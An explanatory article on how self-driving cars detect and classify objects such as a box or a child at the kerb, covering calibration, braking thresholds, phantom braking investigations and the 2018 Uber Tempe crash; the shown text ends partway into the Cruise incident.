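# Object recognition errors in self-driving cars: telling a cardboard box from a child, and why the error rate is hard to bound

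## How a self-driving car perceives the road

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver, based on measurements from its sensors. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Google's sister company Waymo had robotaxis in 15 US cities by October 2026 and was completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Huxiu's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), a Chinese trade article. Tesla, the Chinese company Baidu and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox run rival services.

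Before a self-driving car can brake for an object, its software has to detect the object and, in most designs, identify what kind of object it is. The part of the software that does this, called the perception system, turns sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings. That description is sometimes wrong, and there is little time to correct it.

A self-driving car is travelling at 25 mph, the speed limit, on a residential street. Something brown and about a metre tall is at the kerb 30 metres ahead. It could be a cardboard box put out for recycling or a child in a brown coat. The car covers about 11 metres every second, and if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 9 metres to stop. That leaves 21 metres, or just under two seconds, for the software to get from raw measurements to a decision to brake.

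### From sensor to brake

One of the most detailed public accounts of what happens in those two seconds comes from an accident investigation. In 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, described the car's software step by step in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car is long obsolete, but the order of the steps is still standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives much the same sequence.

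A self-driving car's camera records brightness and colour, so it can pick up a red light, the lettering on a carton or a child's face. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer that from the image. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* notes that the estimate can put objects nearer or farther than they are. These errors get worse in bad weather.

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance directly by firing a laser pulse and timing its reflection. Light travels at a known speed c, so a reflection that returns after a time t came from a distance of ct/2. For an object 30 metres away, t is 200 billionths of a second. Millions of pulses produce a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points on the surfaces in view. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light. But a point cloud has no colour, and a cardboard box and a crouching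 child can produce clusters of points of similar size.

Radar times echoes in the same way but uses radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) notes that radar keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that would blind a camera. But its picture is coarse, and Popular Science reports that radar alone cannot tell an old tyre from a living animal.

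Most robotaxi companies combine cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's current hardware has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Some of the lidars are short-range units that add accurate distances to what the cameras record (Waymo, 2026). Tesla uses only cameras, and engineers disagree about whether that is enough.

The software then merges the measurements and uses them to find objects and locate them, a step called detection. The usual output is a bounding box, a rectangular frame with a position and a size.

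Classification assigns each detected object to a category. A typical classifier chooses from a list that engineers fixed in advance. Uber's list had four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which was for unknown objects. The best available label for a carton, a deer or a mattress was therefore "other".

The software reports a confidence score with the label. Commonly, the network computes a raw number z for each possible label, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The share for label i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the labels. If the raw numbers for the brown object are 2 for pedestrian, 1 for "other", 0 for bicyclist and −1 for vehicle, the shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the software reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.64.

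The shares a classifier assigns to its labels add up to one even if none of the labels fits the object at the kerb. Engineers have to measure separately whether the classifier is right 64 times in 100 when it reports 0.64. Calibration is the match between the reported share and how often the classifier is right.

Sensors deliver many frames a second. Tracking links the detections of one object from frame to frame, which gives its heading and speed. An encounter is the whole meeting between the car and an object, across all those frames. If the software refreshes its picture ten times a second, the time available on the residential street covers about nineteen frames. A wrong label in one of them does little harm if the rest are right, but an error that persists is dangerous. A further weakness in Uber's design was that whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's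 earlier positions when it forecast where the object would go next. An object whose label kept changing therefore had no usable tracking history. Uber changed this after the crash.

The prediction step forecasts how each object will move. Uber's software gave most objects a goal typical of their kind, so it normally expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The assumption that an object will stay still works well for a box at the kerb but poorly for a child. By 2022, Zoox's software computed probabilities for several possible paths of each road user, about eight seconds ahead, and updated them every tenth of a second (Wessling, 2022, *How Zoox robotaxis make predictions while on the road*).

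The planning software then chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the forecast positions of everything else, and a control program converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Errors in the earlier steps carry over into both of these. Waymo (2021) warned that without good sensor data, a car cannot always classify objects correctly, predict their behaviour accurately or make good driving decisions.

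### Misses, false alarms and the limits of training

A miss, or false negative, is a failure to detect or correctly classify something that matters, as when a child is at the kerb and the software detects nothing or labels the child "other". A false alarm, or false positive, is a reaction to a hazard that does not exist, such as braking hard for an empty box.

Engineers can reduce the number of pedestrians a car misses by accepting more false alarms. A car that slows only for objects with a pedestrian score above 0.5 will not slow for a child who scores 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes it slow for that child, but also for many more boxes. If the threshold is too low, the car hardly moves because it keeps stopping for harmless objects, such as the small branches and snowbanks mentioned in Popular Science. False alarms can also hurt people. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the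 University of Illinois, gave the magazine the example of a foam cooler that falls off a truck on a busy highway. If a self-driving car brakes hard to avoid the cooler, a tailgater may hit the car from behind and start a pile-up.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs better sensors or a better-trained network. Training is limited by the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of situations in the data the network learned from. Those data may include a million adults walking upright and only a few dozen toddlers crouching beside cartons, so there is no reason to expect the network to recognize both equally well. Popular Science discusses a Tesla that hit a deer without braking while its driver-assistance software was on, according to the driver. The deer was small, grey and standing on grey tarmac. Mitra and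 William Riggs of the University of San Francisco both thought the network might have had too few images of deer from that angle, though this is only an informed guess.

The company also sets an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Uber confined its Tempe tests to routes it had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, and excluded highways and heavy rain and snow, but it did not restrict driving in the dark. A company can use these limits to keep its cars out of a blizzard, but not to keep cartons or children off a residential street. The brown object at the kerb can therefore be within the operational design domain even though the training data barely cover it.

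### Separate modules or one network

The chain described so far is modular, meaning that each step is a separate piece of software that passes a defined output to the next. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, which in its pure form is one neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. In imitation learning, the usual first stage of training, engineers compare the network's output with what a human driver did at that moment, and the training procedure uses the difference to adjust every layer, including those that process pixels. Engineers don't need to define a pedestrian for such a network. If the human drivers in the data slowed down near children, the network can learn to do the same without any internal entry labeled "child".

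Modular systems lose information at the interfaces between modules, which is a large part of the case for the end-to-end approach. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called such interfaces "artificial bottlenecks" in a June 2026 talk (Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*). For example, if a module scores the brown object 0.51 for "other" and 0.49 for "pedestrian" but passes on only the top label, the planner receives "other" without the 0.49 score for "pedestrian".

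A modular design makes recognition errors easier to find because engineers can record the list of objects that perception passes to prediction. If the car passed too close to a child, they can check whether the child was missing from the list, mislabelled, or correctly labelled but mishandled by the planner. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main strength of modular systems, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the lack of it among the significant problems of end-to-end systems.

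In a pure end-to-end system, a recognition error is visible only in how the car drives. If the car fails to slow for a child, an engineer cannot tell from the steering and acceleration alone whether the network failed to detect the child or detected the child and responded badly. If a recognition error doesn't change the driving, for example because the child stayed on the pavement, the engineer cannot see it in those outputs.

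As a partial remedy, developers can train an end-to-end network to produce object detections as a side task. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes this as a way to make such models more interpretable and robust. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network has extra outputs for things such as vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and that engineers use them to trace a wrong action back to its source. These outputs are weaker evidence of what the car is responding to than a module's object list. A planner that works only from the list cannot react to anything missing from it, whereas the steering in an end-to-end network may depend on internal features that the side outputs do not reflect. The display could then show a pedestrian while the car drives as if there were none. This gap should be smaller if the side outputs help produce the correct action, as Elluswamy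 suggested when he likened them to reasoning traces.

### What the main operators use in 2026

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid design. The company trains its driving model end to end, but the model also produces an explicit intermediate description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another is a vision-language model, a general model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a scene. It is intended for rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Separate onboard software then checks each path the model proposes. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) presents the same arrangement of components.

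A Waymo executive said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried the purer designs and found that they fell short of its safety standard for a service as large as its own. Waymo's competitors use this method, and the blog post that accompanied the interview gives no figures for the comparison.

According to Elluswamy, Tesla uses a single large network that takes in camera video, navigation data, audio and the car's own motion, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Zoox stays closer to the modular chain. Its own description, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), lists five functions: localisation (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning and control. It also includes an independent collision checker with its own perception system. Baidu's self-driving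 arm, Apollo, advertises a large driving model that draws on cameras and lidar and uses a vision-language model to interpret city streets.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast between the two companies is exaggerated, since both now train end to end. That seems right about training, but a practical difference remains for recognition errors. Waymo's model outputs explicit objects, which the company uses to validate the driving while the car is moving, whereas Elluswamy presented Tesla's extra outputs mainly as a debugging tool.

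All these companies can recover at least part of what their software registered at a given moment. But to identify an error, someone must also know what was actually at the kerb, and nobody goes back to check after an ordinary trip. This leaves open what goes wrong when a perception system mistakes a child for a box, how often that can happen, and how anyone, including the company, could know.

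## Box or child: when the label matters

A self-driving car has to brake or drive on before its software can identify the brown object at the kerb with certainty. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, compares the expected loss from each action, where loss measures how bad an outcome is. Let p be the probability that the object is a child who will be in the car's path when the car arrives. If the car brakes hard and there is no such child, it has stopped needlessly, with loss L_brake. If it drives on and there is one, it hits the child, with loss L_hit. In the simplest version, a stop that saves a child and an uneventful drive past a box both have zero loss.

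The expected cost of braking is then (1 − p) × C_brake, and the expected cost of driving on is p × C_hit. Braking is cheaper when

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit).

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless hard stop counts as 10 units of harm and hitting a child counts as 1,000,000. The car should then brake whenever the probability that the object is a child exceeds 10/1,000,010, or about 1 in 100,000, so it should brake even when it is 99.99% sure the object is harmless.

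The threshold for braking depends only on how many times worse it is to hit a child than to stop for a box. A pedestrian threshold of 0.2, read as a probability, would make sense only if hitting a child were four times as bad. The probability p combines the chance that the object is a child with the chance that the child enters the road. If one child in 50 at the kerb steps out just then, the car should brake once the chance that the object is a child passes 1 in 2,000. That is still far below any score at which a classifier would report "pedestrian" as its best guess.

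### How fine the scores are

A classifier can easily output a score of 0.00001 for "pedestrian". The softmax formula gives that score when the raw number for "pedestrian" is about 11.5 lower than the raw number for "other". But the score may not be calibrated. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that judged whether images contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1. On the road, a pedestrian score too close to 0 is the dangerous error, because the car may drive on when it should brake. If one in 1,000 objects that score 0.00001 for "pedestrian" is a pedestrian, the score is too low by a factor of 100.

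The usual training method is partly responsible for detectors' inaccurate scores. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) explain in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that it rewards a network for giving the correct label a score near 1 but does little to make the other labels' scores accurate. Engineers can partly correct the scores after training by comparing them with the true answers on a separate set of examples and fitting a correction curve. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that this brought detectors' scores significantly closer to how often the detectors were right.

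The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort the predictions into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found consistently low calibration errors in clear and bad weather for YOLO networks, a family of fast detectors, though other designs did worse outside the conditions they had trained on. But a low average is a weak guarantee here, because an error of 0.01 would be a good result and is still a thousand times the braking threshold.

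If the software fails to detect a child, there is no score to correct, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. The same review warns that detectors produce many low-confidence detections, which cluster near zero and distort the usual measure of calibration. The braking rule operates in that same range. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) notes that calibration on yes-or-no outcomes makes reliable guarantees difficult for rare events. The error rate is hard to bound in large part because verifying a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take so many examples.

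Weather can undo a correction that worked on a clear day. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes miscalibrated uncertainty in three-dimensional road-object detectors in heavy rain or snow. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment with foggy street images in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still placed objects less accurately. It concludes that a threshold tuned on familiar data does not guarantee a particular miss rate once conditions change.

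### Slowing down early

A car can slow down early instead of either stopping hard or continuing at full speed. How much this helps depends on its stopping distance, which has two parts. A car at speed v travels v × t during the t seconds before the brakes act, then v²/(2a) while braking to a stop at deceleration a. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it travels 6.7 metres during a half-second delay and another 12.8 metres while braking at 7 m/s².

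| Speed | Distance in 0.5 s of delay | Braking distance at 7 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 4.5 m | 5.7 m | 10.2 m |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 12.8 m | 19.5 m |

If a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph, the car is still doing about 18 mph when it reaches the child. At 20 mph, the car stops with nearly 5 metres to spare. Better brakes give a limited benefit because they don't shorten the delay before braking starts. Elluswamy said in a 2022 talk that Tesla's cars can brake at 10 or 11 m/s². At 10 m/s², a car going 30 mph still needs about 16 metres to stop, including that delay.

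Slowing early also gives the software more time to identify the object. Suppose the car first detects the object 60 metres away. At a steady 30 mph, it has three seconds before it must brake hard to stop in time. If it immediately slows to 20 mph at a mild 2 m/s², it has five seconds, and the trip takes about two seconds longer. At ten frames a second, that is fifty frames instead of thirty, and the extra frames are captured from closer up, with more pixels and lidar points on the object.

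Slowing carries a much smaller penalty than a hard stop, so it is justified at a lower probability that the object is a child. If slowing carries a penalty of 0.1 units and halves the chance of a hit, it is worth doing at any probability above 1 in 5 million. In practice, this means slowing for nearly every object that the software cannot rule out as a child.

*Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (Allikivi, Järve and Kull, 2024) models a similar choice, in which a car picks its speed from the estimated probability that the road is clear. A speed setting s earns s points if the road is clear and loses s to the power l if it is not, where l sets how much worse a crash is than a delay. For a true probability c, the best setting is (c / (l(1 − c))) to the power 1/(l − 1). With l = 2 and a road that is clear 98.5% of the time, the best setting earns about 16 points on average. If the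 car's estimate is one percentage point too low, it still earns 13.5 points on average, but if the estimate is one point too high, it loses about 50.

Allikivi and colleagues therefore want calibration methods that deliberately err on the low side, since finite data make perfect calibration impossible. This caution makes the car drive more slowly. On recycling day, with a carton outside every house, a car that slows for each one will do 20 mph for the whole street. That may be fine on a residential street, but not on a fast road. Elluswamy made the same point with the example of a car that drives at one or two miles per hour, which can always stop in time but which nobody would want to ride in.

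### The case for avoiding everything

If the scores are too coarse for the decision, perhaps the car should not depend on them. Sensors can measure which space is filled without identifying whether a child, a carton or a mattress fills it. A car that never drives into filled space hits neither boxes nor children. Treating the two alike means stopping for boxes, which does little harm.

Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, made this argument by showing mannequins that look like people, a person in a Halloween costume, and a crouching pedestrian who could pass for a pile of trash from far away. He said that sorting all of these correctly was "an impossible fight to fight" and that Tesla would rather avoid hitting anything. Even the division between moving and fixed objects had failed in the company's own tests. A pickup truck that looked like a fence was stopped at a traffic light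 for several minutes, and the network for moving objects stopped classifying it as a moving object.

Railway engineers have reached a similar position for a different reason. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) argues that machine-learned obstacle classification for automated rail vehicles is not ready for licensing. Its test obstacles are plain cubes with edges from half a metre to three metres long, and the driving decision depends on whether an obstacle is present. This argument is easier to make for rail vehicles because they follow a fixed path and don't have to adjust how much room they leave a cyclist.

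On roads, the usual way to carry out the idea is an occupancy method, which divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether something fills each one. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the output as a three-dimensional grid whose voxels each hold a 0 or a 1 or, in the semantic version, a class such as "vehicle". The approach grew out of occupancy grid maps in robotics, whose cells each store the probability that an obstacle is there. Its main advantage is that it can handle irregular and unfamiliar objects. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) gives construction debris and overhanging vegetation as examples of things that detectors with fixed categories fail to capture.

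Tesla's 2022 network took about 10 milliseconds to merge images from eight cameras into a single grid, which gave the probability that each voxel was filled. It also estimated occupancy flow, the speed and direction in which the filled space was moving. Without this estimate, the car would brake for a moving vehicle ahead as though it were a wall.

Free-space methods mark the clear road instead of the obstacles. In a common version, a network labels each pixel of a camera image as drivable or not drivable. Elluswamy said Tesla began with this method but moved away from it because the labels have to be converted into three dimensions, where a few pixels near the horizon can greatly change the result. *Differentiable Raycasting for Self-Supervised Occupancy Forecasting* (Khurana et al., 2022) reports that a planner using forecasts of occupied space had up to 17% fewer collisions with objects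 than one based on free space.

After switching to filled and empty space, the software still needs an accurate probability that a stretch of road is empty. According to Riedlinger and colleagues, ordinary detectors give no such probability, and free-space networks lack a well-defined one. Their network estimates how densely objects are likely to occur at each point of an image. Adding up this density over a region A gives Λ(A), the expected number of objects centred there, and the probability that there are none is exp(−Λ(A)). If Λ is 0.05, the region is empty with a probability of about 0.95. To meet the braking threshold, Λ would have to be below 0.00001. The network was well calibrated on street, indoor and drone images, but that result does not establish anything close to this precision. It was also trained on boxes drawn around objects of listed kinds, so its probability that a region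 is empty applies only to those kinds.

### Steam, bags and flat cardboard

The space ahead of a vehicle can be filled by something that isn't solid, such as steam. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week trial of a self-driving shuttle that carried about 1,500 elderly and disabled passengers. In cold weather, steam rose from manholes along the route, and the shuttle's lidar-based software sometimes mistook it for a solid obstacle and braked hard. At times the shuttle kept accelerating and braking until the operator took over. Branches and roadside litter that did not block the way could also hold it up.

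Other harmless things produce similar errors. *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024) describes a test car in Seoul that stopped suddenly because roadside bushes gave lidar returns shaped like vehicles, and its software mistook them for vehicles moving into its lane. Spray from a wet road is worse because it can also hide real objects. *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) cites tests in which spray created ghost objects and hid the vehicle ahead. The paper's remedy is to remove the spray points before detection. Removing them is itself a classification step, and wrongly filtering out part of a child is as dangerous as mislabeling the child.

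A plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same voxels, but a car can safely drive over only the bag. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025) describes a simulated test in which a car with a free lane beside it changed lanes for a plastic bag but not for a garden gnome. The paper found no clear rule behind the choices, though larger objects were more likely to cause a lane change. In a grid of 20-centimetre voxels, a flattened carton either fills a whole voxel and looks like a kerbstone, or disappears into the road surface. To tell such objects apart, the software has to estimate what they are made of, which is a kind of label.

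### The UC Irvine study

A car can also stop needlessly when its sensors have made no mistake. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined how planning software reacts to ordinary objects beside the road. The study tested two versions of Baidu's Apollo (3.0 and 5.0) and one of Autoware, which are both open-source self-driving systems that can run on real vehicles.

The researchers started from 40 simulated drives in eight situations, including following a lane, changing lanes and crossing an intersection. They wrote rules that a sensible driver would follow, such as not stopping in a lane because of an object completely outside it. Their program, PlanFuzz, added boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles that satisfied these rules, and adjusted their positions until the planner gave up the correct manoeuvre. PlanFuzz gave the planner the true position, size and type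 of every object, so recognition errors could not have caused the results.

It found nine flaws, of which the researchers attributed eight to overcautious rules and one to a probable programming bug. In one, Apollo kept 0.4 metres clear of any fixed object, so a box just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane left 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres. The software assumed a car width of 2.11 metres, so it treated the empty lane as blocked and stopped for good. Autoware, which kept 1.2 metres clear, stopped about 10 metres short of two boxes that were well outside the lane and was still there half an hour later. At a stop sign, Apollo waited indefinitely for two parked bicycles because it had counted them as traffic that arrived first.

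UC Irvine (2022) announced that a box, bicycle or traffic cone could make a driverless vehicle stop dangerously, and mentioned a course set up on the UCLA campus. The real-world part of the study was more modest than that suggests, because the driving software was not controlling the car. A person drove a car with a lidar past a cardboard box and a trash can, and the researchers ran the software, Autoware, on the recordings. It detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

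These are old versions of open-source code, and the results do not show how a Waymo or Zoox car behaves today, but the trade-off is still relevant. Wan and colleagues warned that a smaller safety margin might fix the needless stops but make the car less safe, and suggested a margin that varies with speed.

Later work found that ordinary roadside objects can cause recognition errors too. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) rearranged bins, benches, trees and hydrants in a simulator while following official placement rules. The simulated car, running Apollo, broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws tested. It usually became more cautious, hesitating or failing to move off, but in one scene a group of bins caused it to misidentify a red light as green.

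### Phantom braking in cars on sale

The evidence on needless braking ("phantom braking" to drivers) in production cars comes mainly from driver-assistance systems, which have a human at the wheel. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a large case in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA and Tesla had received about 25,900 reports, not counting duplicates, or roughly one for every 27 cars. The typical complaint was that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

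Investigators identified no collisions. Tesla's data partly matched its 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and the company changed its software in early 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that closing it did not rule out a defect.

Trucks have a worse record. NHTSA opened a deeper investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). Of 347 reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. One supplier's braking system had a much lower claim rate than the others on the same truck models, which suggests that better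 engineering can prevent many of these errors.

Complaints and investigations extend beyond Tesla and Daimler. Claims Journal (2019) reported more than 840 complaints about the Nissan Rogue, with 14 crashes and five injuries. NHTSA later stepped up an inquiry into two Honda models over crashes with injuries (TFLcar, *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*). In France, eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint, and the transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults (Topalidou, 2026, *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*).

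None of these counts gives a rate per mile, and drivers are more likely to report a crash than a jolt. Still, the counts show that needless stops can cause harm. Passengers can get hurt even without a collision. On the shuttle for elderly and disabled people, which never exceeded 18 km/h, an emergency stop linked to lost satellite positioning threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries.

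The braking rule can account for harms like these. If one needless hard stop in 10,000 causes a crash with 100,000 units of harm, the average harm per stop rises by 10 units, and the braking threshold rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, which is still very low. But companies deal with false alarms every day and almost never with a miss, which puts pressure on them to make their cars brake less readily. Uber's software, for example, delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid needless stops.

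### Objects beside the path

There is a strong case for stopping or steering around any object lying in the lane, whether it is a box or a child. The label matters more for an object at the kerb that is not yet in the way. A box will stay there unless the wind moves it. A child 2 metres from the car's path who runs towards it at 3 metres per second will be in front of the car in two thirds of a second. If the child starts running when a car at 30 mph is 15 metres away, the car cannot stop in time.

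Occupancy flow does not solve this, because a box and a child standing still both have zero flow. If the car treated every object at the kerb as if it might run, it would slow for every bin and parked bicycle. To slow only for the child, it needs some information about what the object is. Elluswamy said in the same talk that semantic classes could be added to the occupancy grid to help with control.

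Even a correct label may not be enough. A child may be crouching behind the carton or playing inside it, in which case "cardboard box" accurately describes everything the sensors can register. Suppose one carton in 1,000 hides a child, and one such child in 50 comes out in front of the car. Then p is 1 in 50,000, twice the original threshold, and the rule requires a hard stop in front of a correctly classified box. Slowing to 20 mph well before the carton is a much less disruptive way to deal with the same risk, and it works whether or not the software detects what is inside.

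## What counts as a perception failure: cases from the road

Suppose the brown object at the kerb is a child who runs out, and the car hits her. The software may have failed at any of five steps:

- Detection: it never registered anything at the kerb.
- Classification: it registered her but labelled her "other" or "vehicle".
- Tracking: it failed to link one detection of her to the next, so it had no speed or heading for her.
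- Prediction: it had the right label and track but forecast that she would stay on the pavement.
- Response: it forecast her path correctly, and the car still braked too late, too weakly or not at all.

The perception system detects, classifies and tracks objects. Prediction and response come afterward. The distinction matters in practice because a company can spend a year improving its classifier and gain nothing if its planner doesn't slow down for children.

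One way to attribute a crash to a particular step is to replace that step's output with the correct answer, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the car would still have hit the person. Sometimes correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the crash, so the test doesn't always identify a single step.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's test software, with one human operator on board, was approaching at 44 mph, just under the limit. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 metres). The NTSB used the software's logs to reconstruct what happened next.

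| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
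| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software detected an object more than five seconds before the crash and kept detecting it until the end, but never classified it as a pedestrian. At ten frames a second, that would be more than fifty wrong labels in a row, so a majority vote over the frames would not have helped.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's tracking history. It could not calculate a velocity from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. The predictions alternated between these two, and both were wrong because she was walking steadily across the road.

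Even a correct label would have helped the software less than one might expect, because Uber's engineers had not given pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian. If it had applied the correct label only intermittently, the prediction would have failed in much the same way as it did with the wrong labels.

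At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer right around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. This triggered the one-second delay that Uber had added to avoid needless stops. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not warn her that the delay had begun.

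The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also capped the increase in braking at 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. On a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency, without the delay or this limit, would have brought the impact speed below 20 mph. The crash therefore involved a serious response failure as well as a classification failure.

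The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection, a window that closed about two seconds before impact. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

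Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With the standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favors the system, but a British research group's track test with a dummy and a bicycle gave a similar result.

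### Fifty thousand runs of the same route

Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each run covered all of it. The operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber trained them for it. The software, however, had no way to account for such crossings.

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle struck the Uber car in 33 of them, and a passer-by vandalised it in two. In the remaining two, one Uber car hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, and another hit a parked car after its operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. No Uber car hit a pedestrian, so the record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. The record is a poor guide to how well the software recognised people, because attentive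 operators may have kept many errors out of it by braking, as they were meant to, before the software's mistakes caused a crash.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with different software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could account for pedestrians crossing at any point on the road. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 metres per second squared each second. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

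Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for months. The company also reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where a needless stop is less disruptive than at 45 mph.

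### The Cruise dragging

Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and that a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, then pinned her to the ground and dragged her 20 feet before stopping. Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so made the car pull over out of traffic.

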